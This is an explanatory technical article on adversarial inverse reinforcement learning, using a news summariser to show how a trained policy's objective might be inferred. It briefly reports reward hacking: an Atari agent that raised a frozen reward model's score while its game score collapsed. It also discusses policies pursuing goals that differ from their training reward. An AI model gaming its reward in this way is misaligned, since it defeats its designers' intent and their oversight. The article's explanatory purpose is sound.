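# Using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to infer what a trained policy is optimising

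## What does it mean to explain a trained model by the reward it seems to pursue?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring from an agent's behaviour a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody supplies the reward, a score for good and bad moves, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. Researchers first wanted IRL mainly for learning from people, such as drivers and pilots whose skill nobody could write down as a formula. Some have since applied it to artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning, hoping that the inferred reward will help people understand what such an agent tends to pursue across all its behaviour. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a neural network that summarises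 news articles. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers the reward by training one network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an imitator's.

### A summariser as a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state comes next, and a reward. For a program that writes summaries one word at a time, the state is the article plus the summary so far, and the action is the next word. (Real systems use tokens, which may be pieces of words.) Suppose the article reads "The council closed the pool on Monday after a leak" and the program has written "The council". Adding "closed" leads to a new state in which the summary reads "The council closed". *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment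 Feedback* (2023) sets up summarisation this way and includes an end marker among the actions to stop the run. The current state and the chosen word fully determine the next state, whereas a robot that tries to step left may slip.

The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. For a summariser, the policy is the language model itself, because it assigns probabilities to the next word. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, also treats language models in general as policies. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, here the words of one summary in order.

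The reward r(s, a) is a number for taking action a in state s. Training tries to raise the return, the sum of rewards along a trajectory, usually with a discount on the later ones:

E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces; t is the step number, starting from zero; and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Summarisers tend to receive their reward all at once. Xie and colleagues trained theirs on ROUGE, which scores a finished summary by how many words and phrases it shares with one that a person wrote. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the usual set-up for language models, in which the end marker earns the whole score and the words before it earn nothing. With γ = 0.99, a score of 1 is worth 0.55 at the start if it arrives at step 60 and 0.74 if it arrives at step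 30, so discounting by itself would favour short summaries. Language models trained on human feedback mostly avoid this because implementations usually set γ to 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a different reason for that setting, which is that it helps the algorithm treat all the tokens of a response as parts of a single action.

### Local and global explanations

Training produces a network of numbers, but no readable explanation of how it behaves. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to supply one, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field. They commonly divide explanations by scope: a local explanation accounts for a single decision, while a global explanation covers the whole policy. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) mentions examples of both. One local method highlights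 the pixels in a video game frame that influenced the agent's decision. One global method approximates the network's behaviour in every state with a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the state that leads to an action.

For the summariser, a local explanation might pick out the words of the article that led to "closed" at the third step. Even if entirely correct, it might not tell the reader how the program treats the next article. The large number of states is a problem for a decision tree. Xie and colleagues' summariser had a vocabulary of 50,000 words, which gives 125 trillion possible three-word openings for the summary of one article. They argue that trees and rule sets become hard to use as inputs become more numerous and abstract, as in text generation.

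A reward function is an attractive explanation because it can be much smaller than the behaviour it accounts for. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum of features, w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each feature φ measures something about the state and action and each weight w sets how much that feature counts. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known case in which engineers used recorded flights to infer an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, few enough for a person to look over all the weights. The engineers then used those preferences to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

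The other attraction is prediction, since anyone who has the reward and knows how a new situation works can calculate what a competent agent would do there. Arora and Doshi report an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a slight change in the environment, such as in how noisily it responds to actions, probably makes an observed policy useless, while the reward carries over and at most needs extending to new states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Russell and Andrew Ng, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

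Here is the kind of prediction this allows. Suppose the summariser's output is short and mostly in words of its own. It may be aiming at brevity, with the rewording a by-product of cutting, or it may be aiming at paraphrase, with the shortness incidental. ("Aiming at" is shorthand for what the policy's choices consistently favour, and implies no wishes.) As a toy version, let the brevity reward be minus one point per word, and let the paraphrase reward be the share of the summary's words that do not occur in the article. For the article about the pool, compare two candidate summaries:

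| Summary | Brevity reward | Paraphrase reward |
|---|---|---|
| The council closed the pool | −5 | 0 |
| Local authorities have shut the public baths | −7 | 6/7 |

The copied sentence scores higher under the brevity reward, and the other sentence scores higher under the paraphrase reward. If we correctly identified which reward the policy pursues, we could therefore predict its choice on an untested article. Either reward would need to be combined with a further reward for covering the news, because otherwise a blank page would beat both sentences under brevity and a string of irrelevant words would score very well under paraphrase.

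How compact a reward is depends on the task and on the reward's form. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), the reward is often much more succinct than the best policy, especially in tasks that involve planning. But AIRL returns its reward as a neural network, which someone still has to interpret because it can't be read directly like a list of 24 weights.

### The inverse problem and where it came from

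Arora and Doshi define inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of finding the reward function that best explains a set of trajectories from an agent, given the rest of the Markov decision process in which it acts. Researchers conventionally call this agent the "expert" and usually assume that it acts optimally for some reward.

According to the McGill slides, Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of this problem, the inverse problem of optimal control, in 1964 and solved it for systems with a single input. Russell introduced IRL under its present name in 1998, partly as a way to model humans and animals, whose rewards are hard to specify by hand. Two years later he and Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which covers both the case where the whole policy is known and the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. They suggested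 that the method could be used for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine acquires a skill from demonstrations, or to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also found that a large set of rewards fits any given behaviour, a problem the field still faces. The set includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

Many of the early applications were in apprenticeship learning, including the helicopter. Others used the inferred reward to predict what someone would do next, such as which route a taxi driver would take. In one application, the experts were guards patrolling a perimeter, and the learner inferred their preferences in order to get past them.

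Explaining a trained model is closer to the other use that Ng and Russell named, except that the system is artificial rather than natural. An artificial system is easier to study in some ways, because a developer can run a summariser on every available article and read off the exact probability of each word, whereas a pilot can fly only a limited number of flights. But the word "expert" fits a trained model less well, because the model may be bad at its job. Xie and colleagues assume that their expert follows an optimal policy, and also remark that the method requires no particular level of performance from it. Both can be true only if "optimal" means optimal for whatever reward the method infers. A summariser that scores poorly on ROUGE may still do very well by that reward.

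### Training reward, pursued objective, recovered reward

"The model's reward" can refer to three different things. The training reward is the score that training increased, such as ROUGE. The pursued objective is what the trained policy optimises. The recovered reward is what IRL infers from the policy's behaviour.

In the summariser, the training reward, the pursued objective and the recovered reward could easily differ. ROUGE contains no term for brevity or paraphrase. If the human-written summaries in the training data are short and freely worded, a policy could raise its ROUGE score by writing more briefly or by paraphrasing more, and its pursued objective might be brevity, paraphrase or a mixture. The recovered reward is estimated from a finite number of summaries, so it might miss both and assign high reward to a few words that happen to be common in short texts.

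*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes nearly the same distinctions under other names. The "base objective" is the criterion by which training selects a model. The "mesa-objective" is the one the trained network uses in its own internal search, if it runs one, and the "behavioral objective" is what perfect IRL would recover. These terms don't exactly match the ones above. A policy may consistently pursue something without any internal search, so "pursued objective" covers more than "mesa-objective" does. And since no actual method is perfect, a recovered reward at best approximates the behavioural objective. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that a bottle cap arguably has a behavioural objective, behaving like a bottle cap, so the existence of a reward that fits is not very informative by itself.

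CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* distinguishes between the task a designer wants done, the proxy the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. ROUGE is a proxy, because nobody wants overlapping phrases for their own sake.

### Why infer a reward that the developer already has?

A developer who trained a summariser on ROUGE can read the code that computes it, so inferring a reward from the summaries seems unnecessarily indirect.

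One reason to do it anyway is that the model may not have learned to pursue the training reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues, defines the reward-result gap as the difference between the reward supplied and the reward that perfect IRL would recover from the agent's policy. This gap can appear even when the supplied reward is correct. The reward may be too sparse, bad settings may make training stall early, or the agent may explore too little. For example, a summariser that hardly ever tried a bold rewording would not learn how much reward it could get for one. A policy may also have learned to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red, which may learn to seek red things.

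Outsiders may not have the training reward at all. A regulator or a customer can often query a model and collect its outputs, which IRL can use as data. In the same agenda, Leike and colleagues hope for "safety certificates", evidence that would persuade a third party to trust a system, and they count evidence about interpretability among the possible forms. A recovered reward might serve too, but only if the third party could check it. *IR³* (2026) applies IRL to language models to detect reward hacking, the collecting of reward through loopholes, and does not need to recover the exact training reward. But it works by contrasting a trained model's responses with those of the reference policy, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and an auditor may not have access to that earlier model.

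In the third case, a developer has the training reward but cannot interpret it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a neural network trained on people's judgements scores the outputs. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) calls the opacity of this learned reward a key limitation of RLHF, with IRL as one possible remedy. Video games give some idea of how far a learned reward can stray, because it can be compared with the true score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces results from nine Atari games in which the reward learned from human preferences tracked the game's score well in some, such as Beamrider and Q\*bert, and badly in others, such as Breakout and Private Eye. In a further experiment, the researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent on it, and the agent's score from the reward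 model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed.

IRL helps with that opacity only if the reward it infers is readable. A developer can also inspect the reward model directly. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) did this with saliency methods, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output, and found that learned rewards often depend on accidental features of the environment. Inspection can show what the reward model rewards, but the policy may have learned to pursue only some of it. For example, a reward model might reward summaries both for being short and for being reworded, while the policy has learned only to make them short. Inspecting the reward model would reveal both preferences, but the developer would have to read the summaries to see that the policy hadn't learned to reword.

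## How does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward?

AIRL assumes that an expert mostly makes choices that are good by its reward, and makes bad ones exponentially less often. Under this assumption, any candidate reward implies a probability for every trajectory, and AIRL looks for the reward that makes the expert's trajectories most probable. Computing these probabilities directly is usually infeasible, so AIRL uses an imitator and a discriminator.

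### Better choices are exponentially more likely

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the assumption to model the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Drivers sometimes take odd detours. If a method assumes that they always take the best route, one detour rules out every reward under which it was a mistake, and after enough trips the only rewards left may be useless ones, such as zero everywhere. Ziebart and colleagues instead let the probability of a trajectory τ grow with its total reward R(τ):

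P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Z is the normalising constant, the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely. A trajectory with one more point of reward is about 2.7 times as likely, and one with five more points is about 148 times as likely. The formula also fixes the unit of reward, so an expert that chooses very consistently will appear to have large differences in reward between its options.

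The name comes from how they derived the formula. They described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns, and required the model to match the drivers' averages on all of them. Many distributions meet this requirement. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which means the most spread out, because any other would favour some routes over others without any basis in the counts. That distribution is the exponential one above, with R a weighted sum of the counts.

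A summariser chooses one word at a time, so it needs a version of the formula for single actions. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, supplied one that also covers environments where actions have uncertain outcomes. With a discount factor γ, it reads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

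Here s′ is the next state, Q(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the discounted value of what follows, and V(s) is the value of state s. V is a "soft" maximum of Q over the actions, which is close to the largest Q when one action is much better than the rest and higher than it when several are about equally good.

A map from the 2008 paper shows why the soft maximum matters. Three equally good paths connect two points, and two of them share their first stretch. A model that values each action only by its best continuation values both options at the first junction equally, so it gives the separate path a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. With the soft maximum, the value of the shared stretch is higher by log 2 because it leads to two good continuations. The model then gives the shared stretch a probability of two thirds and each path a probability of one third, as it should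 if equal rewards imply equal probabilities.

The same policy results if an agent maximises its return plus a bonus for the entropy of its choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this bonus lets the model account for the expert's poor actions as random mistakes. If the expert makes a mistake systematically, though, the method will tend to infer a reward that favours it. Gleave and Toyer also show that the 2008 and 2010 versions are equivalent in deterministic environments, which include writing text.

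### The normalising constant

To fit a reward with adjustable parameters θ, one maximises the average log-probability of the expert's trajectories:

L(θ) = E_expert[ R_θ(τ) ] − log Z(θ)

Raising the reward of the expert's trajectories increases the first term. The second term limits this gain because Z includes every trajectory, so adding the same amount to every trajectory's reward leaves the objective unchanged.

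The gradient of L gives the direction in which to adjust θ. It is the average rate at which the reward rises with θ on the expert's trajectories, minus the same average on trajectories drawn from the model. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the expert's average feature counts minus the model's. If the model makes more hard left turns than the taxi drivers do, the weight on hard left turns goes down.

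The average over the model's trajectories is hard to compute because their probabilities depend on Z. A summariser with a vocabulary of 50,000 words can produce about 10²⁸² different 60-word texts, and Z has a term for each.

Ziebart and colleagues had a road network with over 300,000 segments and could not list all its routes either. They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the destination and computes, for each segment, the total of exp(R) over all ways of finishing the trip from there. This saves a great deal of work on a map because huge numbers of routes pass through the same segments. It saves no work on text because the summariser's state is everything written so far. Two different openings therefore never lead to the same state, and there are at least as many states as texts.

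### Turning the fit into a contest

One can also estimate Z from samples. Suppose some policy produces trajectory τ with probability q(τ). Then

Z = E_q[ exp(R(τ)) / q(τ) ]

Dividing by q corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others. In principle, any policy that can produce every trajectory works, but the estimate is very unreliable if the policy hardly ever produces those with high reward. For example, a policy that wrote random strings of words would almost never produce a decent summary, so its samples would miss nearly all of Z.

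Guided cost learning, an earlier method from Chelsea Finn and others, deals with this by training the sampling policy as well. It alternates between improving the reward using the current samples and training the policy to maximise the current reward while keeping its choices varied. The ideal sampling policy makes q(τ) proportional to exp(R(τ)), which matches the model's prediction of how the expert behaves. The method produces both a reward and a policy that imitates the expert.

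Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that this procedure is a special case of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces samples such as fake photographs, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a given sample is real. If real samples have probability p and generated ones q, the best possible discriminator outputs

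D = p / (p + q)

In an ordinary GAN the discriminator is a network that outputs D directly, because nobody can calculate p or q. But if the generator is a policy, q is available. A language model, for instance, reports the probability of each word it writes. Finn and colleagues therefore wrote q into the discriminator and left only p to learn, using the maximum-entropy formula for it:

D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ))

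They proved that training this discriminator amounts to the maximum-entropy fit. The value of Z that best separates real from generated trajectories is the estimate from samples, and the gradient for the reward's parameters is the same as in guided cost learning when the current model stands in for the unknown p. The generator, for its part, maximises the reward plus the entropy of its behaviour. (They write everything in terms of a cost, which is the negative of a reward.)

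Because q is a separate term in the formula, the learned part, exp(R)/Z, does not have to change whenever the generator does. It is correct when it equals p, regardless of the generator. Finn and colleagues reported no implementation, but they named language among the problems the approach might suit.

### Why GAIL leaves no reward behind

In the same year, Ho and Ermon (2016) published a similar method, GAIL, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. It uses an ordinary discriminator with no q built into it. Ho and Ermon wanted to learn a policy, and they questioned the need to learn a cost function when the purpose is to imitate an expert, since a cost function doesn't directly tell the learner how to act. GAIL imitated experts well on several simulated locomotion tasks, where its policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance.

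But the discriminator doesn't tell us what the expert is pursuing. When the imitator behaves exactly as the expert does, p equals q, and the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every action in every state. Used as a reward, that constant is consistent with any behaviour. Stopping training earlier doesn't help, because the output depends on the ratio of p to q, and so on the imitator's current faults as much as on the expert.

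AIRL's discriminator also ends at 0.5 everywhere, but it differs in having a separate component that must take a particular, informative value to produce that output.

### The AIRL discriminator and its training loop

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented Finn and colleagues' proposal and found that it learned very poorly, which they put down to the noisy estimates that come from judging whole trajectories. AIRL judges single transitions instead. For a summariser, a transition is the draft so far, the next word, and the draft with that word added. The discriminator is

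D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s))

where π is the policy of the novice, the imitator in training, and

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Both g and h are learned functions, usually neural networks. The function g is the candidate for the expert's reward. The function h gives each state a number, which is meant to capture the value of what comes later and keep it out of g.

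Z no longer appears, but h can play a similar role. In the 2010 formulas, V(s) is the logarithm of a normalising constant for state s alone, and in the best case h learns to approximate V. AIRL therefore replaces one sum that is infeasible to compute with a function that it can train on examples.

Applied to a summariser, Algorithm 1 in the paper goes like this:

1. Collect summaries from the expert.
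2. Set up a novice policy π and a discriminator with its g and h.
3. Let the novice write a batch of summaries.
4. Train the discriminator to tell the expert's transitions from the novice's. This means adjusting g and h to reduce −E_expert[log D] − E_novice[log(1 − D)], the usual loss for a classifier with two classes.
5. Compute the novice's reward for each transition, log D − log(1 − D).
6. Train the novice to collect more of this reward, using any reinforcement learning method that improves a policy.
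7. Go back to step 3 and repeat for a set number of rounds.

AIRL works only from samples of the expert's writing. It does not use the expert's training reward or the probability the expert assigned to each word.

The reward in step 5 simplifies. Since D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π) and 1 − D = π/(exp(f) + π), the denominators cancel:

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a, s′) − log π(a|s)

The first part is the discriminator's score for the transition. The second part is larger for words the novice rarely writes, and its average over the novice's choices equals the entropy bonus in the maximum-entropy model. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) reach the same expression for their extension of AIRL.

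Anyone who implements AIRL from the paper should be careful with the sign of the novice's reward. The background section prints it as log(1 − D) − log D, which would train the novice to be as easy as possible to tell from the expert. Algorithm 1 and the appendix correctly give log D − log(1 − D). The error may come from Finn and colleagues, who correctly use log(1 − D) − log D as a loss for the generator to minimise. Ho and Ermon add to the confusion by labelling the classes the other way in GAIL, where a high D marks the novice.

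### A choice between two words

In a simple example, the first word of a summary can only be A or B. The expert writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The novice hasn't learned anything yet and writes each with probability 0.5.

During step 4, each A from the expert pushes f(A) up with strength 1 − D, and each A from the novice pushes it down with strength D. The pushes balance when 0.8 × (1 − D) = 0.5 × D, which gives D = 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. For B, D is 0.2/0.7 at balance, or about 0.29. Substituting these values into the discriminator formula gives exp(f) = 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. So f is already the logarithm of the expert's probability, about −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B, although the novice is still choosing at random.

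The novice's rewards are then −0.22 − log 0.5 = 0.47 for A and −1.61 − log 0.5 = −0.92 for B. So it should write A more often. It shouldn't write A every time, though, as it would if it took these two numbers as fixed and maximised them, because the rewards change as the novice does. The table gives them for three novices, with the discriminator fully trained against each:

| Novice's probability of A and B | D for A and B | f for A and B | Novice's reward for A and B |
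|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.62 and 0.29 | −0.22 and −1.61 | 0.47 and −0.92 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 and 0.67 | −0.22 and −1.61 | −0.12 and 0.69 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 and 0.50 | −0.22 and −1.61 | 0 and 0 |

The second novice writes A more often than the expert does, so B now earns the positive reward, even though the expert still prefers A by four to one. Once the novice matches the expert, both rewards are zero. The average reward is negative for every other novice, so an average of zero means perfect imitation. It doesn't measure how well the expert summarises.

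The example avoids a complication because every summary starts from the same blank page, so the expert and the novice face this choice equally often. Later in a summary, they may reach the same partial draft at different rates. If the expert reaches a draft twice as often as the novice does, a fully trained f will be too high by log 2 for the words that follow it. This error disappears only as the two come to write alike.

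### What f amounts to

The general derivation takes one line. If the novice has become identical to the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so exp(f) must equal π(a|s), and π is now the expert's policy π_E:

f*(s, a, s′) = log π_E(a|s)

The star marks the value at the optimum. By the maximum-entropy formula for the policy, log π_E(a|s) is Q(s, a) − V(s). This is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy can expect on average in that state. The ordinary advantage averages to zero over the policy's choices, but this one is a log-probability, so it can't be positive, and it averages to minus the entropy. In the example, the average is about −0.50.

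This result is somewhat disappointing for anyone who wants to explain a summariser. The value of f is 1.39 higher for A than for B, which means only that the expert writes A four times as often. A developer could read that from the model's output probabilities without training a discriminator. An outsider who can only collect finished summaries would learn something from f, but it would just be an estimate of the policy.

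The function f also does not separate the reasons for a choice. Q includes everything that follows from an action, so a word may score well because the reward favours that word or because the word makes a good ending easier to reach. AIRL can reveal an objective behind the word probabilities only if it divides f correctly into g and h.

### When g is the true reward

We extend the example by one step, so that the program must write the end marker after A or B. Both the expert and the novice do so with probability 1, which makes f zero at that step. We set γ to 1, and h to zero once the text has ended.

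If g may depend on the word, several divisions fit equally well. One puts everything in g at the first step, −0.22 for writing A and −1.61 for writing B, with h zero throughout. Another gives nothing at the first step and the same amounts at the end marker, with h making up the difference in between. The values of f are identical in both cases, so no amount of training will favour one over the other. (This is an instance of potential shaping, the general way of moving reward around without changing the best policy.)

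If g depends only on the state, its value at the first step is the same whichever word comes next, because the page is blank either way. So g can't account for the preference, and h must be 1.39 higher for the draft "A" than for the draft "B". At the second step f is zero, so g equals h for each draft, and g is also 1.39 higher for "A" than for "B". If the expert's reward depends only on the draft, this is the true difference, because a gap of log 4 (about 1.39) produces odds of four to one.

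Fu and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind. It has these conditions:

- The true reward r depends only on the state, and the expert follows the maximum-entropy policy for it.
- AIRL's g also depends only on the state.
- The environment is deterministic, so a state and an action fix the next state.
- The environment satisfies "decomposability". Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them, and every state must be linked to every other.
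- Training has reached the optimum, where f equals the advantage.

Under these conditions,

g*(s) = r(s) + constant

h*(s) = V(s) + constant

The proof writes the advantage in two ways, once with the learned functions and once with the true ones. For every possible transition from s to s′,

g*(s) + γh*(s′) − h*(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Collecting the terms in s on one side gives

g*(s) − h*(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ(V(s′) − h*(s′))

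The left side doesn't depend on s′, so V − h* must have the same value at every state that can follow s. Because the environment is decomposable, these equalities link all its states, so h* = V + c for some constant c. Substituting this back gives g* = r + (1 − γ)c.

Each condition matters. Qureshi and colleagues point out that AIRL can't recover the true reward if that reward depends on the action as well as the state, and that rewards for walking robots normally do, since they include a penalty for large movements. Making g depend on the action too doesn't help, because g can then equal the log-probabilities, as in the first division above. In an environment with random outcomes, f becomes a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Text is deterministic but not decomposable, because two drafts can follow from the same state only if they are identical except for the last word.

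Meeting the condition about the optimum requires enough data, networks flexible enough to represent the right functions, and adversarial training that converges. econirl's *AIRL*, the documentation page of a software package for inferring rewards, adds that the discount factor must be known and that thin coverage of the states makes training unstable.

### Which quantity is "the reward"?

Fu and colleagues' paper uses "reward" for three quantities. In Algorithm 1 the reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π. In the proof that AIRL performs maximum-entropy IRL, the reward is f. In the recovery theorem it is g. In the middle row of the table, B has a value of 0.69 for the first quantity and −1.61 for the second, and its D is 0.67, which is higher than A's. An explanation that gives "the AIRL reward" for a word therefore has to specify which quantity it is reporting. If that quantity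 is f − log π, the explanation also has to specify the novice, or the number can't be interpreted.

This choice also varies in software. By default, econirl computes the novice's policy from g alone, but the results on its documentation page come from a setting that uses g together with h.

The recovered reward also depends on when in training it is taken. Fu and colleagues report that rewards from the end of training are hard to use for training a new policy from scratch, because they fit the current novice and can "forget" the signal they gave to earlier ones. For example, a novice summariser may produce gibberish early in training, and the discriminator learns to score it low. Once the novice stops producing gibberish, the discriminator gets no more examples that would keep those scores down, because the expert never wrote any. To lessen the problem, Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator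 on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

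## How far can behaviour determine the reward?

The exact probability of every word a summariser might write is not enough to determine a unique reward. If the summariser follows the maximum-entropy model, its behaviour determines the total reward of each summary, up to a unit of measurement and a constant for each article, but not how that total is divided among the words. If the summariser departs from the model, even the inferred totals can be wrong.

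### Constants and scale

In the earlier example, the expert writes A four times as often as B, so A's reward is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. Rewards of 1.39 for A and 0 for B fit this behaviour, and so do 101.39 and 100, because only the difference affects the choice.

The figure of 1.39 also depends on a choice of unit. The general form of the model is P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)/β), where β, the temperature, is the weight of the entropy bonus. The formulas so far set β to 1. With β = 10, the same behaviour implies a difference of 13.9. An observer who doesn't know β can't distinguish an expert with strong preferences and careless choices from one with weak preferences and careful choices. The observer can still compare differences in reward, though. If the expert could also write C, the observer could tell whether the difference between A and B was twice the difference between B and C.

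When runs differ in length, adding a constant to the reward at each step can change which behaviour scores best. An extra point per word favours long summaries, while an extra point per summary changes nothing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that adding a constant to the reward leaves the policy unchanged, which is true in their setting because the agent never stops acting. Fu and colleagues likewise shift their rewards to a common mean before plotting them. The toy brevity reward was itself a constant of minus one point per word, so shifting a summariser's per-word rewards in this way could create or remove a preference for brevity.

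### Potential shaping

A reward can also move to an earlier or later step. Ng, Harada and Russell described the general way of doing this in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping term adds a state's potential to the reward when the agent enters that state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. These changes cancel along a run except at its two ends, so the best policy stays the same. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives two conditions for this: the shaping term must use the same discount factor as the return, and the potential must be zero once the run has ended. According to Fu and colleagues, no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the environment's dynamics are unknown.

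Suppose every summary has three words, the third word ends the run, and γ is 1. "Council closes pool" earns a final reward of 1, and "Council closes school" earns 0.2. We give a potential of 0.6 to the drafts "Council" and "Council closes", and a potential of zero to every other draft and every finished summary.

| Summary and version of the reward | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
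|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council closes pool, original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Council closes pool, shaped | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Council closes school, original | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Council closes school, shaped | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

After "Council closes", the word "pool" beats "school" by 0.8 in both versions, so with β = 1 the expert prefers "pool" by odds of about 2.2 to one in both. A summary that begins "Council shuts" gains 0.6 at the first word and loses it at the second. Other potentials would turn the rewards of 0, 0 and 1 into 0, 1 and 0, or into −5, 2 and 4. The summariser's behaviour gives no grounds for concluding that it aims to open with "Council" or that it is indifferent to "closes", though a reader who saw only the shaped version might conclude both.

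The condition about the end of the run matters because, if the finished text "Council closes school" kept a potential of 1, its total would rise to 1.2 and exceed the better summary's.

Engineers can use this freedom. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) considers adding a separate shaping reward to the original reward for language models, because a score for the whole response gives no feedback on individual tokens.

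Shaping does harm when the environment changes. In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent repeatedly travels from a base to A or B and back. It gains a point for returning from A and loses one for returning from B. A shaped version of the reward gives the same points on the way out instead, for taking action "a" or "b". The agent goes to A under both rewards. If someone then swaps the routes, so that "a" leads to B, the agent still goes to A under the original reward but keeps going to B under the shaped one. This swap can't happen in text, because writing a word always adds that word. For a summariser, the main danger is that people will misread the rewards of individual words.

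### What a perfect observer could recover

Cao and colleagues assume an observer who knows the expert's policy exactly, along with the environment, the discount factor and the temperature. They prove that for any function v of the state, the reward

r(s, a) = β log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

makes π_E the maximum-entropy policy, with v as its value function, and that no other rewards do. So the policy leaves the value function completely open. A count of the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state, which for a summariser means one for every unfinished draft.

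If v is zero everywhere, the reward is β log π_E. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls this reward "myopic" because an agent can follow it without looking ahead. The paper proves that IRL over rewards of this form is equivalent to fitting the policy directly to the demonstrations.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) allows the reward to depend on the next state as well. It shows that a maximum-entropy policy determines such a reward up to potential shaping and changes that keep each action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to a win or a loss at random, we can raise the reward for one and lower it for the other without changing the average. In text generation, each action has a single outcome, so these changes affect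 only impossible transitions, and only potential shaping matters.

Skalse and colleagues also show that shaping changes the total reward of a whole run by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Their proofs assume that runs never end and that γ is below 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a similar identifiability result for runs with a fixed number of steps and a potential of zero at the end. This setting is closer to how language models write.

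For a summariser, s₀ is the article with a blank page, so behaviour fixes the totals up to one constant per article. With γ = 1, this also follows directly from the formula for the maximum-entropy model. If x is the article and y the complete summary, then

R(x, y) = β log π_E(y|x) + β log Z(x)

and the last term is the same for every summary of x. Suppose the training reward were ten points higher for all summaries of sports reports than for all summaries of political ones. The summaries wouldn't show it, because the summariser doesn't choose its articles.

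These theorems assume unlimited data. For limited data, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and each error is counted according to its effect on behaviour. They also prove that no method can do much better in deterministic environments where the model is correct.

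The result holds only if every weight affects behaviour. If article length were a feature, for example, no amount of data would determine its weight, because the feature has the same value for all summaries of an article. The result also does not cover neural network rewards, which AIRL normally uses.

### Summaries the expert never writes

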